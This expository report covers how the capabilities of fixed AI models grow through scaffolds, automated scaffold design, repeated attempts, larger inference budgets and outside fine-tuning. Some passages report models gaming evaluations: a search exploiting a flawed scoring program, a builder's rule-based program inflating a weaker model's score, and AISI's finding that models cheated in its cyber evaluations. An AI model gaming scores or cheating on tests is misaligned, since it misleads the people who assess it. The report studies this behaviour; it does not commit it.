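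After the first good scaffolds appeared, the best score rose by about 3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and not at all for GPT-5.5, both older models. On the day the benchmark launched, an outside system called Arcgentica scored 36.1% on the public games with Opus 4.6, or 39.0% under the current scoring rules. In July, Fox and colleagues reached 42.4% with the same model, its best public result at the time. With GPT-5.5, they scored 41.2%, slightly below the 45.1% that Rodionov's system had reached in May within the same limit of 500 moves, but they used about a sixth as many tokens. This is only rough evidence, because the period is a few months and most teams soon moved on to newer models.

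A similar jump had occurred on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of static puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) verified a score of 54% for Gemini 3 Pro in a scaffold built by an outside team, Poetiq, compared with 31% for the model alone. The scaffold is a *refinement loop*, which repeatedly generates possible solutions, checks them and uses the results to improve them. It raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $31. Much of the gain therefore came from extra inference compute, unlike Astra's.

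ARC Prize expected developers to build general improvements of this kind into their own systems, and newer models seem to depend less on elaborate scaffolds. In an updated study, Lehmann and colleagues ran four models from late 2026 on the public games, with and without simulations. All four averaged at least 98.68% in every version. GPT-6.2 Sol reached 100% for about $31, while the run with Claude Opus 5 less than four months earlier had cost $2,986. Simulations still reduced the number of moves for the GPT-6.2 models, but they could barely raise scores that were already close to 100%.

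### From closed games to open-ended work

These games suit a scaffold unusually well because the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, the game shows the result at once, and a level is either complete or not. A log can therefore contain everything that has happened, and a program can check a simulation exactly. ARC Prize says that the benchmark does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Even a change in appearance can matter: when Han and colleagues drew the same games in three dimensions, the score in VISTA fell from 99.0% to 84.1%.

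Better memory does help in some less predictable settings. Fox and colleagues tested their log on NetHack, a dungeon game with random maps in which a death ends the episode. With the log, the agent could look up how it had died in earlier episodes. Over five episodes with GPT-5.6, the average best score was 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it.

Gains are much smaller when the comparison scaffold already has a good memory. Karten and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 in Prime Agent and in Claude Code on nine tests with long texts or long tasks, and the two scores were within 2 points of each other on seven. In a separate experiment, agents spent days trying to train a small language model in fewer steps, and the choice of scaffold mattered little compared with ordinary variation between runs. Commercial coding agents already keep their history and summarise it when necessary, so their users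 cannot expect a gain like Astra's from the same fix.

A very low score in a bare scaffold is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. But the 100% scores are little guide to how much a scaffold could improve work that lacks exact feedback. An agent redesigning the web shop from the delivery example could log every command and run every test, but it could not write a program that correctly predicts what customers will buy.

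## Scaffolds designed by AI systems

Engineers usually improve a scaffold by hand. They read the records of failed runs, work out what went wrong, change the software and test it again. In 2026 several research teams had coding agents do this work instead. If agents can do it well, upward drift no longer depends on how many engineers work on a model or how fast they work. Agents could search overnight for a better scaffold for any model, including older ones that engineers have stopped working on, as they seem to have done with Claude 3.5 Sonnet once its successor came out.

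The Darwin Gödel Machine (Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues, 2025), an early system of this kind, is a coding agent that modifies its own code. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups it with systems that can also modify their own improvement procedure, so that one change can affect how the agent makes the next. But the agent does not choose the tests used to judge its changes, and *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such systems can improve only as far as those tests allow.

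### How Meta-Harness searches

*Meta-Harness*, from March 2026, has a simple goal. Let M be a model with frozen weights, X a type of task and H a scaffold. Running M in H on a task x produces a record τ of the prompts, tool calls and outputs, and r(τ, x) is the score for that run. The search looks for

H* = argmax over H of E[r(τ, x)], with x drawn from X and τ from running M in H on x.

H* is the scaffold that gives this model the highest average score on tasks of this type. For the web shop, X could be the kinds of bugs that turn up in its code, and r could be 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't.

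1. Take a few existing scaffolds. Run the model in each of them on a set of search tasks, and save the code, the scores and the full records in folders.
2. Have a coding agent (Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6) look through the folders for the causes of failures. It can open anything from any earlier round.
3. Have the agent write one or more new scaffolds, each a single Python program.
4. Discard programs that fail a quick check. Test the rest on the search tasks and save the results in the same folders.
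5. Return to step 2. After the last round, test the best scaffolds on tasks the agent has not seen.

A typical run tests about 60 scaffolds in 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

The log of one search, on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, shows how the agent uses the records. Its first two scaffolds fixed plausible bugs but also told the model to clean up after itself, and the score fell from 64.4% to 58.9% and then 57.8%. In the third round, the agent concluded that the clean-up instruction had lowered the score by leading the model to delete files it still needed. Without that instruction, the score rose only to 63.3%. Three more attempts to change the instructions or the work loop also failed. In the seventh round, the agent left both alone and added a list of the computer's files, programming languages and other software to the first prompt. This change took about 80 lines of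 code, saved the model a few turns of looking around, and was the best of the run.

The full records turned out to be essential. In an experiment on text classification, the researchers limited what the agent could see.

| What the agent could see | Median accuracy of its scaffolds | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and summaries written by a model | 34.9% | 38.7% |
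| Code, scores and full records | 50.0% | 56.7% |

The same experiment suggests that the gains were not just luck from trying many scaffolds. Among the same number of scaffolds generated without using earlier results, the best reached 44.2%. Two older search methods did about as well, reaching 43.3% and 45.6%.

### What the search gained

In the text-classification tests, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, had to predict criminal charges from case descriptions, diseases from symptoms, and the starting materials of chemical reactions. With the scaffold from the search, its accuracy averaged 48.6% on new examples, compared with 40.9% for the best scaffold made by people. The new scaffold lists every possible answer, shows a relevant example of each, and then shows pairs of similar cases with different answers. Most of the gain came from criminal charges, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%, while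 accuracy on chemical reactions fell slightly. On nine other sets of texts not used in the search, the lead over the human-made scaffold was only 2.9 points.

In mathematics, the agent designed a method for finding useful worked solutions in a collection of more than 500,000 solved problems. The method raised the average score of five models on 200 olympiad-level problems by 4.7 points. The researchers describe all five models as held out from the search, but they had used one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, to choose the final scaffold. Excluding it makes little difference, since the other four gained about 5 points on average. More importantly, an ordinary keyword search of the same collection added 3.4 points, so the automated design itself contributed only about 1.3.

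On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the search produced the highest score reported for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model.

| Scaffold | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 37.6% |
| Goose | 35.5% |
| Terminus-KIRA | 33.7% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 29.8% |
| Terminus 2 | 28.3% |
| Claude Code | 27.5% |
| OpenHands | 13.9% |

The lead over Goose is about two tasks out of 89. The researchers also used the same 89 tasks to search for scaffolds and to test them, because the benchmark is small and expensive to run. They checked for code written for particular tasks, but a scaffold can suit a set of tasks too closely without naming any of them.

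### Scaffolds from a stronger model

With Haiku, a stronger model designed the scaffold for a weaker one. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied this arrangement in 72 runs, using 3,900 questions about what people in a story believe or want, such as where someone will look for an object that was moved in their absence. In each run, a "builder" model received 195 of the questions with their answers, wrote a scaffold for a weaker model, and improved it after a few trials. The researchers then tested the weaker model with the finished scaffold on all 3,900 questions.

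Without a scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 49% across the four sets of questions. All 57 scaffolds written for it raised that score, to 76% on average.

| Who wrote the scaffold | GPT-5.4-mini's score |
|---|---|
| No scaffold | 49% |
| GPT-5.4-mini itself (average of 6 runs) | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest reasoning effort (average of 6 runs) | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 (average of 6 runs) | 88% |
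| GPT-5.5 (best run) | 91% |
| Human researchers | 94% |

Many of these scores are higher than the 62% that the larger GPT-5.4 reached without a scaffold. Scaffolds also helped more when the model writing them thought for longer. GPT-5.4-mini scored 71% with scaffolds that Opus 4.7 wrote at low effort and 86% with those it wrote at its highest effort.

But in the best run, the builder had written a program that answered 86% of the questions without calling GPT-5.4-mini. The program recognised the type of question and worked out the answer by fixed rules. In a run by Opus 4.7, rules answered practically all the questions and the score was still 88%, so a far weaker model in that scaffold would have scored about the same. Across the runs with a record of how each answer was reached, the share answered by rules correlated strongly with the score (0.72, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

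The rules worked best on BigToM, a set of questions that usually reveal whether a character saw the important event. Code answered about 94% of those questions, but only 36% of the ones in MuMA-ToM, which involve several people and free-form dialogue. Qian and colleagues argue that finding such regularities is a real skill of the builder, not cheating. That is reasonable if the purpose is to test the builder. But the 91% is misleading as a measure of what GPT-5.4-mini can do, because most of the answers come from ordinary software that would run equally well without the model.

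The scaffolds that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself added 17 points when it worked in Codex and 22 in Cursor, another coding tool. These gains were about half of what GPT-5.5's scaffolds added on average. More than 60% of the gain came from BigToM, where the score rose from 50% to 98%. On MuMA-ToM, the score barely changed, from 46.9% to 47.4%.

A stronger model also had less to gain. Scaffolds raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score from 76% to 87% on average, almost entirely because of BigToM. In 9 of 20 comparisons on individual question sets, the scaffold lowered the model's score. Instructions that correct a weak model's mistakes can interfere with a model that already answers correctly.

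### Benchmarks of scaffold design

Theory-of-mind questions are short and regular, so they may make scaffold design look easier than it is. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as designers on a wider range of work, covering web research and hard exam questions, office tasks, and general agent tasks. Each designer had up to 48 hours and 20 rounds to improve a minimal scaffold, which ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash in every case. Designers could practise on 160 tasks, and the final score came from 448 others.

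All nine models improved the scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the overall score from 29.7 to 46.3, and Claude Opus 4.8 raised it to 45.8. A combination of three human-made scaffolds, one for each type of work, scored 47.5, so the best models came close to matching specialist engineers within two days. GPT-5.6 Sol's run cost more than $500, while DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 9.4 points for less than a dollar. These figures exclude the cost of running the tasks.

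However, about four fifths of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain came from the search tasks, where the score rose from 11.7 to 44.5. The starting scaffold could run commands but had no tools for searching the web or reading pages until the designer added them. The gain on office tasks was only 3.2 points. On general tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffold beat the human-made one by 59.4 to 56.3, but the difference was two tasks in a single run. Huang and colleagues also picked tasks on which better scaffolds had produced better results in earlier trials. This makes designers easier to compare, but the gains are probably larger than they would be on an ordinary mix of work.

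A simpler kind of search changes only the prompt. *HERO* (Lu, Ossowski and colleagues, 2026) improved prompts for writing database queries and Python functions, mostly with GPT-5, and raised the success rate by 7.6 points on average. It runs the generated programs to see which mistakes a new prompt fixes and which it introduces, and it rejects prompts that copy answers from the training examples.

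### Models that improve their own scaffolds

GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, and a more capable model may design its own scaffold better. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three open models design their own scaffolds without help from a stronger model. Each model attempted a set of tasks, received a summary of its recurring failures and proposed small changes to its scaffold. The system kept a change only if it raised the score on that set or on a second set and lowered neither score.

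Every model scored higher on all three benchmarks. GLM-5 gained 3.5 points on SWE-bench Verified. On AppWorld, where an agent carries out errands in simulated apps, GLM-5's score rose from 44.4% to 85.0%. Many of the scaffold changes were simple. MiniMax M2.5 wrote instructions for itself to create the required output file early and to try a different approach after 50 tool messages. The AppWorld changes mainly made the agent fetch all the relevant data from the apps and end its tasks correctly.

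Two cautions apply to these gains. First, Zhang and colleagues call the second set of tasks held out because the model never saw records from it, but scores on those tasks were used to decide which changes to keep, so the final scores on them are somewhat too high. Second, the starting scaffold was deliberately minimal. The final scores on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 41.5% to 55.5%, below the 65% that mini-SWE-agent had reached with another model by July 2025. The models and tasks differ, but some of the improvement probably only made up for a weak start.

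The gains are much smaller when the model starts with a good scaffold. Wang and colleagues ran four automated methods with GPT-5.4, starting from mini-SWE-agent and Codex, on banking tasks and Terminal-Bench 2.0. After up to 20 rounds, the average success rate had changed by −2.2 to +6.6 points and had fallen in 5 of 16 cases. Their own method, AGE, gained 3.5 to 7.9 points. It uses GPT-5.4 both to write the changes and to do the tasks. AGE had an advantage because they designed it after studying how the other methods had failed on the same benchmarks.

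Automated search seems able to turn a simple scaffold into one about as good as a commercial product, but it has not yet gone far beyond that. When Opus 4.6 searched for a better scaffold for itself on Terminal-Bench 2.0, it reached 76.4%, only 1.7 points more than the best human-made scaffold it had started from. In *Evo-Bench*, GLM-5.2 started from a minimal scaffold and raised its own score from 38.0 to 48.4. About two thirds of the gain came from the search tasks, where the starting scaffold lacked web tools. AGE's best result with mini-SWE-agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 was 71.8%, slightly above the 69.9% that GPT-5.4 scored in unmodified Codex.

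### Gains that stall, do not transfer or are not real

In *Evo-Bench*, most designers stopped before using all 20 of their rounds, and several found a good scaffold early and then made it worse. But when Huang and colleagues gave two of the models 24, 36 and 48 hours, the results improved with each increase. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, the round that produced the winning scaffold ranged from the first to the twentieth across runs. These searches have no clear point at which they stop finding improvements, but none has run for months.

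A scaffold that raises the average success rate can also fail at tasks the original solved. Each of the 16 scaffolds in the audit solved some tasks that the original had failed in all eight attempts, and failed every attempt at some that the original had solved. One scaffold raised the success rate by 5.2 points, with 13 tasks gained and 10 lost. Some of these changes are ordinary variation, since Liu and Han found that rerunning the same scaffold changes many outcomes. But records of individual runs also show new faults, such as stopping before the work was finished.

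The improvements did not reliably carry over to other tests. The four scaffolds developed from mini-SWE-agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 raised GPT-5.4's success rate on that benchmark, but all lowered it by 0.2 to 2.3 points on DeepSWE, a different programming benchmark. Those developed on banking tasks gained 0.8 to 2.7 points on a related customer-service benchmark. Huang and colleagues ran a new search for each model, which shows that their method works with different models. It does not show that a scaffold developed for one model suits another, although they describe their scaffolds as transferable between models.

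Luck and extra computation may explain some of the gains. *SEAR* (2026), a paper on self-improving robots, cites research that attributes a substantial part of apparent self-improvement in agents to luck. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compares scaffold search with repeated attempts, or revisions of a single attempt, on the same budget. It reports that the search had no consistent advantage and that its gains carried over poorly to new tasks. A search that costs hundreds of dollars is worthwhile if the scaffold will be used for thousands of similar jobs, but for a few hard problems it may be better to let the model try again.

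An automated search will also exploit any weakness in the scoring. Luo and colleagues asked a small model to fit circles into a square, using a scoring program that did not check whether the circles overlapped or extended outside the square. The model soon scored 35.5, far above the best known valid score of about 2.64, but its answer was invalid and its true score was zero. The researchers had left these gaps on purpose and used a separate, reliable check to expose them. Open-ended work may have no such check, in which case neither the agent nor its developers can easily tell whether a new scaffold is better or only scores higher.

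### Who may help a capped model

How much a capped model improves depends heavily on who designs its scaffold. A stronger model gives the largest automated gains, but if the cap applies to every model, no stronger one is available. The 91% in the theory-of-mind experiment would then be out of reach by that route, and the 68% that GPT-5.4-mini achieved alone would be the better guide. However, a company might keep a stronger model for internal use, or a stronger model might have written scaffolds before the cap took effect. Those scaffolds would still work, because a scaffold is an ordinary program that can run without the model that wrote it. A regulator who wants to know how capable a capped model is should therefore test it with the best scaffolds that any model has already produced.

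Human engineers could still design scaffolds under any cap on training. Their scaffolds still had a small lead over AI-designed ones in the theory-of-mind tests and overall in *Evo-Bench*. In practice, engineers would also use the capped model as an assistant, so it would be hard to separate human work from self-improvement.

The case of the capped model working alone matters most for how fast drift could happen. A model near human level might design scaffolds about as well as an engineer, at a small fraction of the cost and for thousands of kinds of task at once. Improvements that would take people years could then arrive in weeks. Drift would happen sooner, though the eventual total might not be any larger.

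The total could grow much larger if each better scaffold also made the model better at designing the next one. So far there is little sign of this. HyperAgents, one of the four methods that Wang and colleagues tested, lets the agent rewrite its own improvement procedure. It gained 1.8 to 6.6 points, while AHE, which only changes the agent that does the tasks, gained 2.1 to 5.9. Twenty rounds may be too few for the effect to appear, and frozen weights may also limit the gains. In one of Luo and colleagues' experiments, progress levelled off when the weights stayed frozen but continued when the researchers also trained the model.

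## Repeated attempts and larger inference budgets

The simplest way to get more from a fixed model is to let it try again or work for longer. Both methods need only more inference compute, with no new scaffold or training, and both can raise scores a great deal. But extra attempts are useful only if someone can tell which one succeeded, and extra working time helps far more with some kinds of task than with others.

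### Coverage

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails all of k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds, called *coverage*, is therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem on 2% of its attempts has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems solved in at least one attempt, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On competition problems from MATH, the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 82.9% coverage with 100 attempts and 98.4% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system of the time fixed 43% with one attempt. The much smaller Pythia-160M rose from 0.3%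 on MATH with one attempt to 57% with 10,000, but many of those successes were probably lucky guesses, because only the final answer was marked. On a set of competitive programming problems, where guessing rarely works, every Pythia model scored zero after 10,000 attempts.

The average success rate is a poor guide to how fast coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, will grow with more attempts. A score of 2% could mean a 2% chance on every problem, in which case 100 attempts would solve about 87% of them. It could also mean that the model always solves 2% of the problems and never solves the rest, in which case coverage would stay at 2%. Real benchmarks fall in between. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had that same chance, coverage would reach 96% after ten attempts.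 The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

### Recognising the right answer

Coverage equals performance only if the verifier makes no mistakes. Suppose a model is right on 2% of its attempts, and the verifier accepts every right answer but also 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 200 right answers and 196 wrong ones. The first answer it accepts is therefore right only about half the time, however many attempts the model makes.

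Iyengar gives the general formula. Let τ be the share of right answers the verifier accepts and f the share of wrong ones. An attempt is both right and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). After k attempts, the chance of submitting a right answer is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k).

The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer. It approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows, so the ceiling is a/s, the share of accepted answers that are right.

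| Attempts | At least one answer is right | The submitted answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 16.8% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 49.6% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 50.5% |

A better verifier that accepts 0.1% of wrong answers raises the ceiling to 95%. On a harder problem, which the model solves on 0.2% of attempts, the original verifier's ceiling is 9%. A verifier is therefore least reliable on the problems that need the most attempts.

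When Brown and colleagues increased the number of attempts per MATH problem from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose by more than 15 points. The accuracy of the best method they tried for choosing an answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Programming tests also accept some wrong answers. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write at least 200 solutions to each short programming problem in HumanEval. They accepted solutions that passed the original tests, then checked them with a much more thorough set. For many of the weaker models, the share of accepted solutions that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy in a single attempt, so no number of attempts could have matched it. They also calculated the best number of attempts when a wrong solution does harm, such as a bug that reaches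 customers. It was often below ten even if computation cost nothing, and for some weak models it was zero.

Iyengar's study extends this work to more verifiers and to coding agents, though much of its data comes from older models. It found that a stronger model's wrong solutions are more likely to pass HumanEval's original tests, which accepted 1.5% of the wrong solutions by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with the 2024 result, because a weak model writes so many more wrong solutions that they still make up a larger share of the solutions that pass. But it suggests that tests that caught nearly all of an earlier model's mistakes may miss many of those made by a capped model near human level.

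A strict verifier can also lower the success rate when there are few attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent with 32 billion weights fixed 32.5% of the bugs in one attempt. When a model checked each fix and rejected the doubtful ones, the rate fell to 25.1%, because some of the rejected fixes were right and the agent had no second attempt. With four or more attempts, a fairly strict check worked best. The best verifier also varies by subject. Weaver, which combines the scores of many verifiers, picked a right answer on 86% to 93% of the problems in one mathematics test, compared with about 81% for model judges. On GPQA's PhD-level science questions, its rate was 43%, lower than that of a single model judge. Adding judges doesn't reliably help either, because they often make the same errors.

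### Longer attempts

Unlike repeated sampling, which starts over each time, a long attempt lets an agent build on what it has already found, provided its scaffold preserves it, as the better ARC-AGI-3 scaffolds did. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, and added AISI's earlier results from two sets of security tests. All the models in the main experiment used the same minimal scaffold with compaction. A model could submit an answer, then revise it and submit again, up to 999 times. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each submission was right.

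| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Limit in the experiment | Average gain above the usual limit | Curve at the higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | Flat for all six models |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Mixed |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | Rising for all six models |
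| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Flat for the two oldest models, mostly rising for newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | Flat for most models |

McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as "rising" if it was gaining at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens, which is a low bar. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models. The gains on the two programming benchmarks are small partly because the usual limits are already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on those benchmarks by about 25%.

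These results measure coverage as much as performance, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was right, even when the model had received no feedback and could not identify the correct one. In the runs without feedback, counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Scores did not drop on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept a correct fix once they found it. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points when the model was told whether its answer was right and 9 points without that feedback. People who ask expert questions outside a test cannot give the model this feedback, because they don't already know the answer.

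The researchers also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones on the same total budget. Splitting the budget raised the chance of at least one success from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. On the mathematics and programming benchmarks, where an agent needs many steps to make progress, the gain was only 3 to 6 percentage points. The newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget, and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long attempt on both FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench.

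### AISI's security exercises

AISI's security tests come closer to showing what a model can do unaided with a large budget, because the model can tell from the computer it is attacking whether the attack has worked. In the shorter tests, a model has to find a piece of hidden text. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

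Larger token budgets greatly increase time horizons. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models could do tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours, with an 80% success rate. With 50 million tokens, the figure was about 14 hours. AISI finds that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a person needs, with millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first.

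The Last Ones, a longer exercise, is a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, and was still making progress at the token limit.

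A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 successes in 10 attempts for a newer version of Mythos Preview and 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5. The new Mythos version also solved a second exercise, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. The new version has different weights, so this improvement does not count as upward drift. Its curve on The Last Ones flattened before 100 million tokens, with the average number of steps completed high but short of the full exercise. The curve for the much older Claude Sonnet 4.5 also flattened, apparently because the model had reached the limit of its ability.

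More recent results show that success can depend heavily on the model. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest exercise so far, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models, with their cyber safeguards turned off, succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A larger budget might have helped GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sonnet 4.5 plateaued early, which shows that extra tokens do not always let an older model catch up.

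In July 2026 UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some recorded successes may not reflect the skill a test was meant to measure. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are also easier than attacks on well-protected networks because they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

### Tasks with and without exact checks

Formal proofs have the best verifier available. In a language such as Lean, a program checks every step of a proof and never accepts an invalid one, so f is zero and the ceiling is 100%. If the checker rejects a valid proof, for example because it runs out of time, the model can try again, as Stroebl and colleagues point out. Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write Lean proofs of competition problems, and with enough attempts it proved more of them than the much stronger GPT-4o did in one attempt.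 Coverage and performance are the same for formal proofs, so a budget that allows more attempts translates directly into more solved problems. However, the checker does not test whether the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant, and a model that never finds the key idea will fail however often it tries.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares the attack challenges in Cybench with BOTS v1, a defensive benchmark in which an agent searches records for evidence of an intrusion. Larger inference budgets raised success on Cybench but brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, because agents often used the extra budget on further searches after they had already missed the key piece of evidence. An investigator may get no sign that an answer is wrong, whereas an attacker finds out at once when an attack fails.

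Agents doing open-ended work may not use their full budget. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two agents that each had to carry out a research project and write a paper. Each spent less than half of its inference budget. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. In one run, the agent ruled out six approaches in the first fourteen hours and then never changed its solution, although it had 110 hours left before the original deadline. A scaffold can prompt an agent to continue, as testers did by hand for GPT-5.5 on another benchmark. But more work may not improve the result without a reliable way to tell a better paper from a worse one.

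### Cheaper inference as a source of drift

If people could already have paid for a large inference budget at release, the gain from that budget is part of the elicitation gap at release. As prices fall, people can get the same gain without spending more, and for them it is upward drift. If the cost of running the same weights falls by a factor of r each year, a budget that bought k attempts at release buys k × r^t attempts after t years.

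Suppose a model is right on 2% of its attempts, the budget buys ten attempts at release, and the cost per attempt falls to a third each year (a made-up rate).

| Years after release | Attempts for the same money | Success with an exact verifier | Success with a verifier that accepts 2% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 1 | 30 | 45% | 35% |
| 2 | 90 | 84% | 49% |
| 3 | 270 | Nearly 100% | 51% |

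With the imperfect verifier, nearly all the drift comes in the first two years.

It is hard to establish how quickly the cost of running unchanged weights falls. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites Erol and colleagues, who found yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. All of these figures include the effect of new models, and none isolates the cost of running the same weights. When a small new model matches the score of a large old one, reaching that score costs less, but the old model costs as much to run as before.

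Cheaper chips and more efficient software for running a model should reduce the cost of both of Erol and colleagues' tests by about the same factor. If so, that factor was probably no more than about three a year, and better models account for the rest of the larger fall in cost. This is a rough inference from two tests, and developers can also change their prices for commercial reasons.

AISI's increase from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is a factor of 20, and how soon falling prices would offset it depends heavily on the uncertain rate of decline. If prices fell 13-fold a year, the larger budget would cost what the smaller one originally did after 14 months. At a threefold yearly fall this would take 2.7 years, and at a 1.5-fold fall, more than seven. Better ways of dividing a budget add a little more. In Iyengar's programming experiment, stopping as soon as the verifier accepted an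 answer saved 5% to 25% of the budget without lowering the success rate, and spending the savings on unsolved problems raised that rate by about half a point.

For a single task, though, cost may not be much of an obstacle even at release. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and “larger tasks use more compute”* distinguishes between agents using more tokens because their tasks are larger, and would also cost more if a person did them, and agents using more computation relative to what a person would cost. Only the second makes AI less competitive with human work. At $60 per 50 million tokens, a billion tokens would cost $1,200, which could still be less than a skilled person's pay for the weeks of work such a run might replace.

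Cheaper inference may therefore mainly let more people afford the best results a fixed model can achieve, and afford them more often, while doing less to improve those results. The main exceptions are tasks with an exact verifier and a very low success rate per attempt. If a model finds a proof once in a million attempts and each attempt costs $1 at release, the expected cost is $1 million. If the price falls threefold each year, the expected cost after three years is about $37,000.

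## Fine-tuning by outside developers

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and train the model further. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can restrict fine-tuning, watch for misuse or withdraw the model, but it has no such control over copies on other people's computers. For this reason, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that a rigorous risk assessment of such a release should test how a malicious user could feasibly modify the model, including by fine-tuning. A ban on new pretraining would still leave every model with published weights open to improvement by anyone who has a copy.

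### Ways to train a released model

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to reproduce example answers. For each example, the training program adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the words that come next.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, a verifier scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The developer doesn't need to supply example answers, but if the model never gets a problem right, training has no correct answer to reinforce.

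*Low-rank adapters* reduce the computing resources either method needs by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to them. A layer might contain a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of about 16.8 million weights. The correction is the product of two narrow grids, for example 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together have about 131,000 numbers to train, or 0.8% as many as the full grid.

### Qwen2.5-32B in 2025

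Alibaba released Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, in September 2024. Over the next six months, several outside teams fine-tuned it and reported scores on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition.

| Date | Version | Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Alibaba's own fine-tuned version | Alibaba's general post-training | 26.7% |
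| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Supervised, on about 800,000 examples prepared with the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6% |
| January 2025 | s1 | Supervised, on 1,000 problems with reasoning written by a Google Gemini model | 56.7% |
| March 2025 | DAPO | Reinforcement learning, without a stronger model's answers | 50% |

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *s1* that their training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, the equivalent of about seven hours on one chip. Their score was measured with a technique that makes the model think for longer, and was 50% without it. The rows are not perfectly comparable, because s1 started from Alibaba's fine-tuned version and the other two from the pretrained model. One more correct answer also raises a score by 3.3 points.

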